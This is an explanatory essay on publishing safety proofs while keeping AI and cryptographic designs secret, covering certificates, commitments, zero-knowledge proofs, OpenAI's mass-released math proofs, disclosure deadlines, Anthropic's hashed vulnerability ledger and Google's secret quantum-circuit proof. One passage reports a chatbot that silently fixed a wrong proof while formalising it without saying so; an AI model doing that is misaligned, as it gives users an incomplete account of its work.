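# Publishing safety proofs for AI systems while keeping their design secret

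## What a safety proof says, and what publishing it can reveal

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Engineers have long proved such statements about chips, communication protocols and control software, and some researchers hope to do the same for artificial intelligence. The usual way to convince an outsider is to hand over the proof and a full description of the system, since the proof is about that description. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting conflict between regulators and customers, who want evidence that a product meets its safety requirements, and the company that built it, which wants to keep the design secret.

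AI developers also have a non-commercial reason for secrecy. A proof may disclose capability-enabling detail, meaning knowledge of a system's design, training or implementation that would help others build a comparably capable one. A developer who thinks such systems are dangerous in careless hands has reason both to prove its own system safe and to keep the proof unpublished.

### A valve that never opens beyond 80 per cent

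Suppose a developer has built a controller for a valve on a pressurised tank. Once a second, the controller takes a pressure reading from 0 to 10 and sets the valve to a new opening. The developer claims that the valve never opens beyond 80 per cent. The valve starts shut, and the controller follows a secret rule that sets the new opening, in per cent, to half the old opening plus four times the pressure reading.

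The specification is the precise statement of the claim, such as "At every second after start-up the commanded opening is at most 80, provided that the gauge reads between 0 and 10." "The valve never opens too far" is too vague. Even a system that meets the precise specification can be unsafe. The specification covers only the commanded opening, so a valve that sticks wide open does not violate it, and if the gauge jams at 12, the guarantee no longer applies.

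A two-step argument can settle the claim, which no amount of testing can do because the pressure can vary in infinitely many ways. First, the valve opening starts at 0, which is at most 80. Second, if the opening is at most 80 at one second, then at the next it is at most half of 80 plus four times 10, which is again 80. These two steps are a proof certificate, which is data that lets a checker confirm a proof without having to find it. The checker goes through the certificate and confirms each step. It is usually a program, but a person could check this certificate by hand.

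Finding a certificate can take insight, luck or a lot of computing. The developer might have tried ten thousand arguments at random before finding the two lines, or got them from an AI system that nobody trusts, but the checker does the same arithmetic in every case. The definitions by Berrang and colleagues require that no valid certificate exist for a system that violates its specification, and that checking a certificate take only polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They do not require that every safe system have a certificate, so a developer's failure to produce one does not show that the system is unsafe.

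The proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to guarantee its conclusion. For the valve, this includes the checking program, the compiler that turned the controller's source code into machine instructions, the chip, and the assumption about the gauge. It also includes the assumption that the controller bolted to the tank is the one the two lines describe.

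### Proofs from a model that nobody outside could use

A very large recent release of mathematics illustrates the separation between finding a proof and checking it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They came from a model the company had not released. Many of the proofs also came in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42 per cent, and the figure was about the same in late November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) appeared.

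Readers can check a Lean certificate without the model. One of the manuscripts, which is 199 pages long, claims that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the theorem is nine lines long and takes its definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A mathematician who trusts Lean can therefore read the nine lines, confirm that they express the theorem, and let Lean check the proof. Leech and colleagues also link to a replication of the check.

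Manuscripts without a certificate need human readers to check them. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised fourteen more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts near his own field and found only one with a Lean verification.

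Even a flawless Lean check does not show that the written argument behind a formal proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true theorem with a wrong proof and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and the proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted, but the written argument was still wrong.

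They found a subtler mismatch in an earlier OpenAI proof, announced in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, though by a different route from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

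In a safety proof, a faulty English explanation would matter little. A regulator who wants to know whether the valve stays below 80 per cent doesn't need the engineer's explanation if the certificate is good. A faulty formal statement is more serious, because the machine would then have verified a different claim from the one intended. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

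Machine checking leaves human readers to compare a theorem's formal statement with what it is supposed to be about. Mathematicians can make that comparison for the zeta function theorem because the function is public. The theorem isn't about the model that found it, so OpenAI could keep the model secret without making the statement harder to read. Secrecy does obstruct the comparison for a safety proof, because the proof is about the system itself. If the statement is "controller C never commands an opening above 80", a reader who can't see C can't tell whether it is the real controller or a toy that never opens the valve.

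One way to avoid disclosing C is to prove a theorem about every system that meets certain assumptions. Cryptographers do this with security reductions, which show that breaking a system would also solve a problem they believe to be hard. Another way is to replace C with a cryptographic stand-in, which ties the proof to one particular hidden object. Google has used a zero-knowledge proof this way for a claim about a quantum circuit it kept secret.

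### What a developer might withhold

"The design" is several things, and they are worth different amounts to a rival.

The weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the most immediately useful. In the valve controller they are one half and four. Someone who copies a large model's weights and knows how to run them has the system without paying to train it, but learns little from the weights alone about how to build a better one.

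The architecture is the layout of the computation, without the learned numbers. For the valve, it is "some share of the old opening plus some multiple of the pressure". A rival who learns only the architecture must still find the numbers, which for a large model means paying for data and computing power. But the rival no longer wastes effort on layouts that fail.

A well-funded rival probably gains most from the training method, which covers what data to use, in what order, and with what feedback. With it, the rival can train new models as often as it is willing to pay to, including models larger than the original.

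Then there is the idea that makes the system work. For the valve, it might be that carrying over part of the old opening keeps the valve from slamming back and forth. Such an idea can fit in a sentence and may apply to architectures its inventor never considered. A company can replace leaked weights with a better model, but competitors who learn the idea can keep using it.

Developers decide item by item what to disclose. In July 2025, after an unreleased OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the critic Gary Marcus asked how its architecture differed from its predecessors', what each problem had cost and what form the training data took. OpenAI kept all of this private, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. By October 2026 the company was disclosing a little more. OpenAI's *Sharing AI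 progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and announces ten summaries of the model's reasoning. An advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported. OpenAI did not even name the model, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

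A competitor can learn about a developer's methods from a harmless-looking figure, such as the time spent. Leech and colleagues inferred from the three hours that OpenAI had not used swarms of 10,000 agents this time, though it had before.

### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The stand-in for a secret controller begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string, or recover an unpredictable file from its string. Changing one character of the file changes the whole string.

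A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it, so its owner cannot change the secret later. A hash of the secret alone would nearly suffice, but it exposes a secret that is easy to guess. If the developer published the hash of a valve limit between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 whole numbers and compare. The developer therefore joins a long random number to the secret before hashing, and publishes only the result. To open the commitment later, the developer reveals both the secret and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the published value.

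A cryptographic commitment must be hiding and binding. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) defines these terms informally. Hiding means that the commitment reveals nothing about the secret, and binding means that nobody can open it to a different value. The paper describes how an AI company could commit to its model's weights and later show a regulator that it had behaved honestly, or prove to a customer that an answer came from the promised model and not a cheaper one.

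A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing a checker that a statement about the secret is true while revealing nothing else about it. For example, a person can use a stack of numbered cards to prove that they know the solution to a Sudoku without revealing it.

Ann has solved a hard sudoku and wants to convince Ben that she has without spoiling it for him. She secretly picks a random relabelling of the digits (every 1 becomes a 7, every 2 a 4, and so on), writes her relabelled solution on 81 cards and lays them face down in the grid. The cards are her commitment, which Ben cannot see and she can no longer change. Ben then chooses one of 28 checks, which are the nine rows, the nine columns, the nine boxes and the full set of squares with printed digits. Ann turns over only those cards. In a row, column or box, Ben should find nine different digits. In the printed squares, two cards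 should match exactly when their printed digits match. Ann then gathers up the cards, picks a fresh random relabelling, and they start again.

The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: an honest prover can convince an honest checker of a true statement. If Ann has a solution, she passes every round.
- Soundness: nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. If Ann has no solution, at least one of the 28 checks must fail however she lays the cards, so she survives a round with a chance of at most 27/28. Her chance of surviving 500 rounds is about one in 79 million.
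- Zero knowledge: the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Ben sees either nine digits in random order or the printed clues under a random relabelling. He could have produced both at home, without any solution, so they cannot have taught him anything about Ann's.

In the digital version, cryptographic commitments replace the cards. A hash of those commitments can replace Ben's choices, since Ann has no practical way to control the result. She can then publish one proof that anyone can check, instead of repeating the process with each doubter.

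In the valve example, the developer commits to two numbers, a and b, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that neither is negative and that 80a + 10b is at most 80. This is the second line of the original certificate with the secret numbers hidden. A reader learns that the hidden controller respects its limit, but also that its rule is "a times the old opening plus b times the pressure", so this particular proof hides the weights but reveals the architecture. The trusted base still includes the belief that the committed controller is the one on the tank, and it now also includes the cryptography.

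### When the certificate gives the secret away

A zero-knowledge proof hides only what the prover commits to without publishing. The method of Berrang and colleagues publishes both the specification and the certificate, and they warn that either might completely determine the secret system, which would in principle let anyone able to check the proof reconstruct it. They leave users to choose a specification and certificate that are safe to publish, and call a systematic way of doing so an open problem.

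For example, a natural way to write the second line of the valve proof for a machine is as an instruction to add half of "the old opening is at most 80" to four times "the pressure is at most 10", which gives "the new opening is at most 80". The multipliers, one half and four, are the controller's weights, so a developer who published this instruction would reveal them even if the controller itself were encrypted.

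Something similar may have happened with another of OpenAI's mathematical claims. On 26 October 2026 the company said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. The committee then released the Lean code without the explanation. Within hours, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile commentary, other groups were using AI agents to derive their own explanations from the code. Outsiders could not compare these with the withheld pages at the time, so the episode is better evidence that people will attempt such a reconstruction at once than that they will succeed. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* recounts that the committee, criticized for its secrecy, published the remaining material after about a month.

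Any attempt to prove something about a secret system invites four questions:

1. What is public? The answer includes the specification, the certificate and any stray figures about cost or size.
2. What is hidden: the weights, the architecture, the training method or the underlying idea?
3. What must the reader still trust, among people as well as programs?
4. Did the secret hold? The answer is often provisional, since someone who has quietly reconstructed a design has little reason to announce it.

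## How security researchers disclose flaws, and Anthropic's ledger of hashed findings

Security researchers often have to warn the public that something is dangerous without revealing the details. AI developers could borrow several of their rules, the oldest of which is Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy learns how it works. Its users then have to protect only the key, a short secret that they can easily change. If they relied on keeping the design secret, a leak would force them to start again with a new one. Security researchers contemptuously call such reliance "security through obscurity".

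The principle counts against a safety proof about a secret system only if the guarantee depends on the secrecy. If the valve controller's two secret numbers leaked, rivals could copy the controller, which the developer hid the numbers to prevent. The valve would still never open beyond 80 per cent, because the proof holds no matter who knows the numbers. But if a developer claimed that nobody could trick its AI system into misbehaving, and this was true only because attackers had never seen the weights, the guarantee would end once the weights leaked.

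### Silence, full disclosure and deadlines

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't cover what someone should do after finding a flaw in software that millions of people already use. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes two opposing positions. Supporters of "No Disclosure" think that publishing a flaw shows attackers how to exploit it. Supporters of "Full Disclosure" reply that people can't guard against a flaw they haven't heard of, and that publicity pushes companies to fix it.

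Most of the field has settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maintainer first and publishes the details after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The period between the report and publication is called the embargo. ISO/IEC 29147:2018 is an international standard for the practice.

Without a deadline, the maintainer decides how long the embargo lasts. Some members of Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-finders, worked that way for over a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix (CERT/CC, 2000). It reasoned that researchers who see no prospect of orderly publication often publish on their own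 to force the company to act.

The current limits come from CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026):

| Who found or received the flaw | If no fix appears | If a fix appears in time | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Details on day 45 | Details on day 45 | Probably sooner |
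| Project Zero | Details on day 90, with 14 days' grace if a fix is close | Details 30 days after the fix | 7 days to fix it, with 3 days' grace |
| Anthropic | Details on day 90, with a possible 14-day extension | Full details generally 45 days after the fix | 7 days to fix it, with a possible 7-day extension |

All three allow exceptions. Project Zero had granted ten in 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design.

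Deadlines seem to work. Google Project Zero reported 1,927 flaws between February 2015 and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and the remaining 60 became public unfixed. Project Zero argues that those 60 did little harm, because its reports usually describe only one of several flaws needed for an attack, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in. Both the figures and this defence of the policy come from Project Zero itself, though anyone can check the dates in its public tracker.

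Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it, giving only the vendor, the product and the dates. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), the running list of these announcements, showed six flaws still unfixed after their deadlines, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. These few facts let outsiders see when Google misses a deadline set by its own team.

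AI has put these timetables under strain. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's view that the 90-day window rests on assumptions that no longer hold, first among them that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only one who has spotted it. Project Zero never assumed that, and set deadlines partly because attackers kept finding the same flaws as its own researchers. The speed of attackers is a more serious change. They have long compared software before and after a fix to find the flaw, but language models can now turn that comparison into a working attack in minutes. Withholding the details for 30 or 45 days gives users time to install the fix, but it doesn't protect them from attackers who can work out the flaw from the fix itself.

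There is still a case for embargoes. Greg (2026), a contributor to a mailing list hosted by the security project Openwall, pointed out that language models find flaws faster than they write correct and secure fixes. Dropping the embargo would interrupt maintainers more often without getting them more fixes.

### How the ledger works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has faced this problem on an unusual scale. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026), which gave selected companies an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. It soon had thousands of findings that it wanted credit for but couldn't yet describe.

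Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of its findings on a dashboard. Each finding first appears only as a hash. An entry dated 1 November 2026, for instance, shows little besides a hash beginning 7a7d464d009b. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the maintainer, the entry also shows its status, its discovery date and how severe each assessor thought it was. An entry from the day before had reached that stage, and both Claude and an outside security firm had rated the flaw "high". Anthropic names the project and the type of bug, and releases the file behind the hash, only when the disclosure window closes.

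Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. A reader downloads the entry's file, runs the public SHA-3-512 function on it and compares the result with the hash in the ledger. The file contains the project, the title, the location of the flaw in the code, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings at the time and a second hash, which is of the demonstration attack. Its fields are sorted and it has no spare spaces, because even one extra space would change the file's hash.

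The documentation lists no random number among the hashed contents, so in principle outsiders could test guesses against the hash. This shouldn't matter for most findings, because an attacker who suspected a flaw in a particular program would still have to guess Anthropic's description of it word for word.

A match proves that Anthropic had those exact details by the day the hash became public, but not that it had them by the "date committed" printed beside the hash. That date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. This matters because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches. Garrity (2026) observed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the company added nothing between the launch on 22 May and late August. If an entry first appeared in the August batch with a June date, an outsider with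 saved copies of the page could confirm only the August date.

Hashes also allow a well-known trick, in which someone commits to a thousand different predictions, reveals the one that comes true and deletes the rest to seem able to predict the future. Anthropic guards against this with a rule that it never removes a hash. When it withdraws a finding, the hash and commitment date stay in the ledger with the status "withdrawn", and the entry is struck through if Anthropic had never revealed the finding. A finding withdrawn after its release normally keeps its full text too, marked with the date and the reason.

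Readers can therefore count the withdrawn findings, but they can't read the ones that Anthropic never revealed. Five months into the project, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. He took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claimed accuracy, which is a little unfair because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the file, since the new version needs a new hash. Readers can't tell whether a withdrawal corrected a typing error or retracted a report of a flaw that never existed.

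### What outside firms and maintainers have to check

A hash can be valid even if the report is mistaken, so someone else has to establish that the flaw is real and serious and that nobody had already found it.

Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce findings, judge the severity of each and write reports for the maintainers. By 2 November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. The confirmed flaws include duplicates of known bugs and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so "confirmed" means only that the bug exists.

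Most reports never went through this review. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 findings, of which 1,862 had passed review by an outside firm. The other 3,225, or 63 per cent, went out directly, and Anthropic notes on its dashboard that they may include false positives. Its disclosure policy of March 2026 had said that a human researcher has generally confirmed the finding in each report. In May, Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that maintainers sometimes asked for the unchecked findings. The November dashboard lists such requests as only one of the reasons for sending them.

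Maintainers are the last check, and they were struggling. They had acknowledged 3,635 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629. The ledger had 7,349 entries, including withdrawn findings and findings not yet reported. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article in which Melissa Hathaway treats this as a national problem and calls for investment in automated repair.

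Outside firms agreed with Claude's severity ratings more often than maintainers did. The firms gave the same rating as Claude for 88 per cent of the 1,868 findings that both had rated. They disagreed most about the worst category, accepting Claude's rating for only 170 of the 302 findings it had called critical. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic attributes the difference to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude can't see. That may well be true, but a flaw's severity depends on how people use the software, and maintainers know more about that.

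Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had a similar experience on a small scale. Garrity recounts that Stenberg received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

The hardest thing to tell from the ledger is whether a finding is new, because two descriptions of the same bug produce completely unrelated hashes. Anthropic itself at first missed many duplicates among its own findings, and its total of reported findings fell between the October and November updates after it discovered them. Garrity also found 18 published cases in which the maintainer had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw.

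Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, so he has some interest in finding fault with a rival source. But he was able to audit the ledger. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) counted ten hidden findings that had passed the 90-day limit by June. He also noticed that Anthropic promises in its policy to release details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but elsewhere gives a 45-day wait after the patch. He does not report in either of his audits that anyone recovered a flaw from its hash. When a hidden finding became public early, the more likely cause was that somebody else had found the same bug.

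The hashes do very little to help readers judge the findings during the embargo. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding details in its May update and just saying "trust us". The ledger reduces the trust required only after the files come out, when anyone can follow the steps and see whether the attack works.

### Capabilities have no patch

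The embargo on a software flaw can end once its maintainer has released a patch and enough people have installed it. Knowledge of how to build a capable AI system can't be patched. If a developer discovers a training method that produces much more capable models at the same cost, there is no maintainer to warn, because nobody can stop the method from working. After 90 days the details are as useful to a careless builder as they were on the first day.

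Coordinated disclosure carries over to flaws in AI models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which AI companies tell one another about significant risks they discover and ways to reduce them. If someone finds a question that tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, the chatbot's developer can act as the maintainer and change the model.

Project Glasswing involved both situations. Maintainers could in time patch the flaws that Mythos Preview found, and Anthropic's policy set deadlines for publishing them. The model's ability to find flaws had no patch and no release deadline, so Anthropic withheld the model from general release. In May 2026 it planned to release the model once it had much stronger safeguards, and it expected many other companies to build equally capable models soon. The capability would therefore stay restricted until the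 safeguards were ready or rivals caught up, and neither had a known date. The delay gave defenders time to repair their software, but a delay helps in this way only when the thing at risk can be repaired.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) had made a similar but more general argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether publishing research would help attackers more than defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a defence exists and how hard it is to put in place everywhere.

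Software flaws do well on this test, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Physical locks do worse. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

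Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI research is closer to the case of the locks. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The vulnerability in that case is people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects synthetic voices might help, but deploying it could mean monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

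Their argument is mainly about malicious use, whereas a developer with a safety proof may worry more about a well-meaning rival who builds something dangerous by accident. An appendix extends the framework to such accidents, where the remedy is to fix the technology itself. Researchers could delay publication until they have done so. Such a fix is about as close as AI research comes to a software patch, but it works only if later users of the research adopt it.

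The best argument against secrecy is that it achieves almost nothing, because others will soon make the same discovery. This argument came up in 2019, when OpenAI held back the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and released their own version to show how easy it was. Rowan Zellers, whose team built a fake-news generator called Grover, added that defenders need such models to study the threat. If both points are right, withholding research mostly hinders the people who would have used it for defence.

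Shevlane and Dafoe answer that every researcher in a field can use the excuse "someone else will publish it", and that the excuse comes true if they all act on it. They want researchers to ask what policy the whole field should follow. They also point out that far more people can rebuild a model from a paper than could have come up with the paper's idea.

The GPT-2 episode supports that second point. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published a description of how the models worked, so the students showed only that withholding weights offers little protection once the method is public. Showing that withholding a method is futile would require cases in which outsiders found the method independently. Anthropic's expectation that rivals would soon match Mythos Preview offers some support, but it was a forecast, and rivals could reach the same capability by a different method. The reply is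 therefore strong for weights and much less certain for training methods and ideas, which are the secrets a safety-minded developer would most want to keep.

Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that researchers publish defensive work selectively. A safety proof that disclosed no design would be an ideal candidate, provided nobody could work out the design from it. A ledger of hashes can't provide such a proof. Anthropic's hashes become useful when it releases the files, but a developer who wants to keep a design secret permanently will never release the file, so readers would have nothing to compare its 128-character hash to. Google had this problem with an attack on cryptocurrency that it didn't want to publish, and Babbush and Neven report that it used a zero-knowledge proof instead.

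## Google's zero-knowledge proof about a secret quantum circuit

The attack Google withheld targets elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets and much ordinary web traffic. A user picks a secret number k, adds together k copies of a fixed point on a curve, and publishes the resulting point. A computer can do this almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover k from the published point. The wallet is safe only while recovering k remains impractical. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer recover k. No existing quantum computer is nearly big enough to run the algorithm on real keys, so specialists debate how big one would have to be.

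They mostly count logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the machine's working memory after error correction, and each consists of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are elementary operations that largely determine how long the computation takes. A quantum circuit is the list of operations to perform, and a designer can often reduce the number of qubits by using more gates, or the reverse. Until March 2026, the published design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million of them. The design with the fewest logical qubits needed about 1,100, but it used more than 100 billion gates.

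### What Google claimed and why it hid the circuits

On 30 March 2026 Google Quantum AI, with co-authors from Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation, released *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a whitepaper with much lower figures. It reported two circuits. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run either, a roughly twentyfold reduction. If the machine did the first half of the computation in advance, it could find a key about nine minutes after receiving the public point. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might derive the key while the payment was still waiting.

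The team had published its earlier attacks in full, including the best known circuits for breaking the RSA cryptosystem. This time Babbush and colleagues feared that a detailed circuit would serve as a blueprint for criminals. They still wanted people to know the computing resources an attack would need, because users who overestimate them may delay moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They also didn't want to publish their estimates without evidence. A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, and Babbush and Neven pointed out that an unsubstantiated estimate can itself be an attack on the currency. They had discussed the disclosure with the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow their example.

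Gidney, who found the improvement, recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he made the discovery about a year before and meant to write it up as usual, but met resistance to publishing it at all. He thought code-breaking quantum computers were unlikely to exist within a few years, but he put the chance above 10 per cent, which is enough to worry anyone who works in security. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and he admits that he needed little persuading because he had always wanted to publish one.

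Opinion outside Google was divided, and some people were torn. Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that an early warning of the result had reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs and did not publish the answer. The cryptographers he most respected, who had decades of experience with such findings, told him the analogy was wrong and advised publishing.

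### Running a public program on a secret circuit

Google made its proof with a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is software that runs an ordinary program on a private input and proves that the program ran correctly and gave a particular public output. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a toy example of a program that adds two numbers. Someone privately enters 2 and 3 and gets a proof that the output was 5. A reader can verify the proof but can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

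The zkVM that Google used, SP1, compiles the program into instructions for a simple processor. The processor's state before each instruction determines its state afterward, so a correct run can be written as a table in which each row follows from the one above by a fixed rule. SP1 turns those rules into equations and proves that a hidden table satisfies them. Google's run took billions of processor cycles, so SP1 split it into pieces of about four million instructions, proved each piece separately and combined the results into one proof. The combined proof is not guaranteed to hide the input, so SP1 wraps it in a second kind of proof, called Groth16, which is short and does hide it.

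The public program was a simulator of quantum circuits, and the private input was Google's circuit. An ordinary computer can't simulate most large quantum circuits. But the most resource-intensive part of Shor's algorithm here is repeatedly adding points on the curve, which is ordinary arithmetic. Google built its point-addition circuits from a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can simulate, and named them "kickmix" circuits.

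Given a secret circuit, the program does the following:

1. It computes the circuit's hash and makes it public.
2. It uses the bytes of the circuit to generate 9,024 random test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input and stops with an error if any answer is wrong.
4. It counts qubits and operations, and stops with an error if the circuit exceeds the limits that Google has claimed.

The proof therefore reveals a hash and upper limits on the resources used. The limits are 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for the circuit that saves memory, and 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates for the one that saves gates. Both circuits have a limit of 17 million total operations. The exact counts could be lower.

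A commenter on Aaronson's blog asked how anyone could know that the hash belonged to the circuit Google had described. Gidney replied that the hash comes from the circuit that passed the tests. The same program computes the hash and runs the tests, and the proof covers both. An entry in Anthropic's ledger has no such link to a working attack until the company releases the file.

The hashes later changed, even though they were meant to commit Google to particular circuits. For the first version of the whitepaper, Google hashed the circuits as the program stores them in memory, and for the second it hashed the circuit files directly. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits are identical. Readers can still check the old hashes against the old software, but they can't confirm that the old and new hashes come from the same circuits without seeing the circuits.

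The ceilings are for a single point addition, and a complete attack needs many. Shor's algorithm calls for 2 × 256 additions on a 256-bit curve. Using a look-up table, the circuit can do 16 of them at once, which leaves 32, and known shortcuts remove another four. Each of the remaining 28 needs the secret circuit plus 3 × 2<sup>16</sup> Toffoli gates for the table, so the circuit that saves memory costs

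28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates,

which is within the 90 million Google announced. The same sum for the other circuit gives 64 million. The table also takes 16 more qubits, for totals of 1,191 and 1,441. None of this arithmetic is part of the zero-knowledge proof. Readers have to follow it in the whitepaper, as they would any published argument.

Explaining the proof revealed a little of the circuits' design. They do their arithmetic with classical operations, handle additions in batches, and clear some of their scratch memory by measuring it. Babbush and colleagues judged that these details would not help an attacker, because recent papers on the subject had used the same methods.

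### What passing 9,024 tests proves

If Google had chosen the test inputs itself, it could have picked ones on which a faulty circuit happened to work. Deriving the inputs from the circuit prevents this, because even a small change to the circuit produces an entirely new set of tests. A hash can replace Ben's choices in the sudoku game in the same way.

A circuit that gives wrong answers on a fraction p of all inputs passes 9,024 independent tests with probability (1 − p)<sup>9024</sup>:

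| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | about 1 in 2<sup>130</sup> |
| 0.1 per cent | about 0.012 per cent, or 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01 per cent | about 41 per cent |

The middle row is less reassuring than it looks, because a dishonest prover can try more than once. The prover could add a pair of operations that cancel out, which changes the tests but not what the circuit does, and repeat this in private until the circuit passed. For a circuit wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, this would take around 2<sup>130</sup> attempts, which nobody can make. For one wrong on 0.1 per cent, it would take about 8,300 on average, which is easy. The proof therefore rules out an error rate of 1 per cent, but not rates much lower than that, unless the reader also trusts the prover not to have retried in this way.

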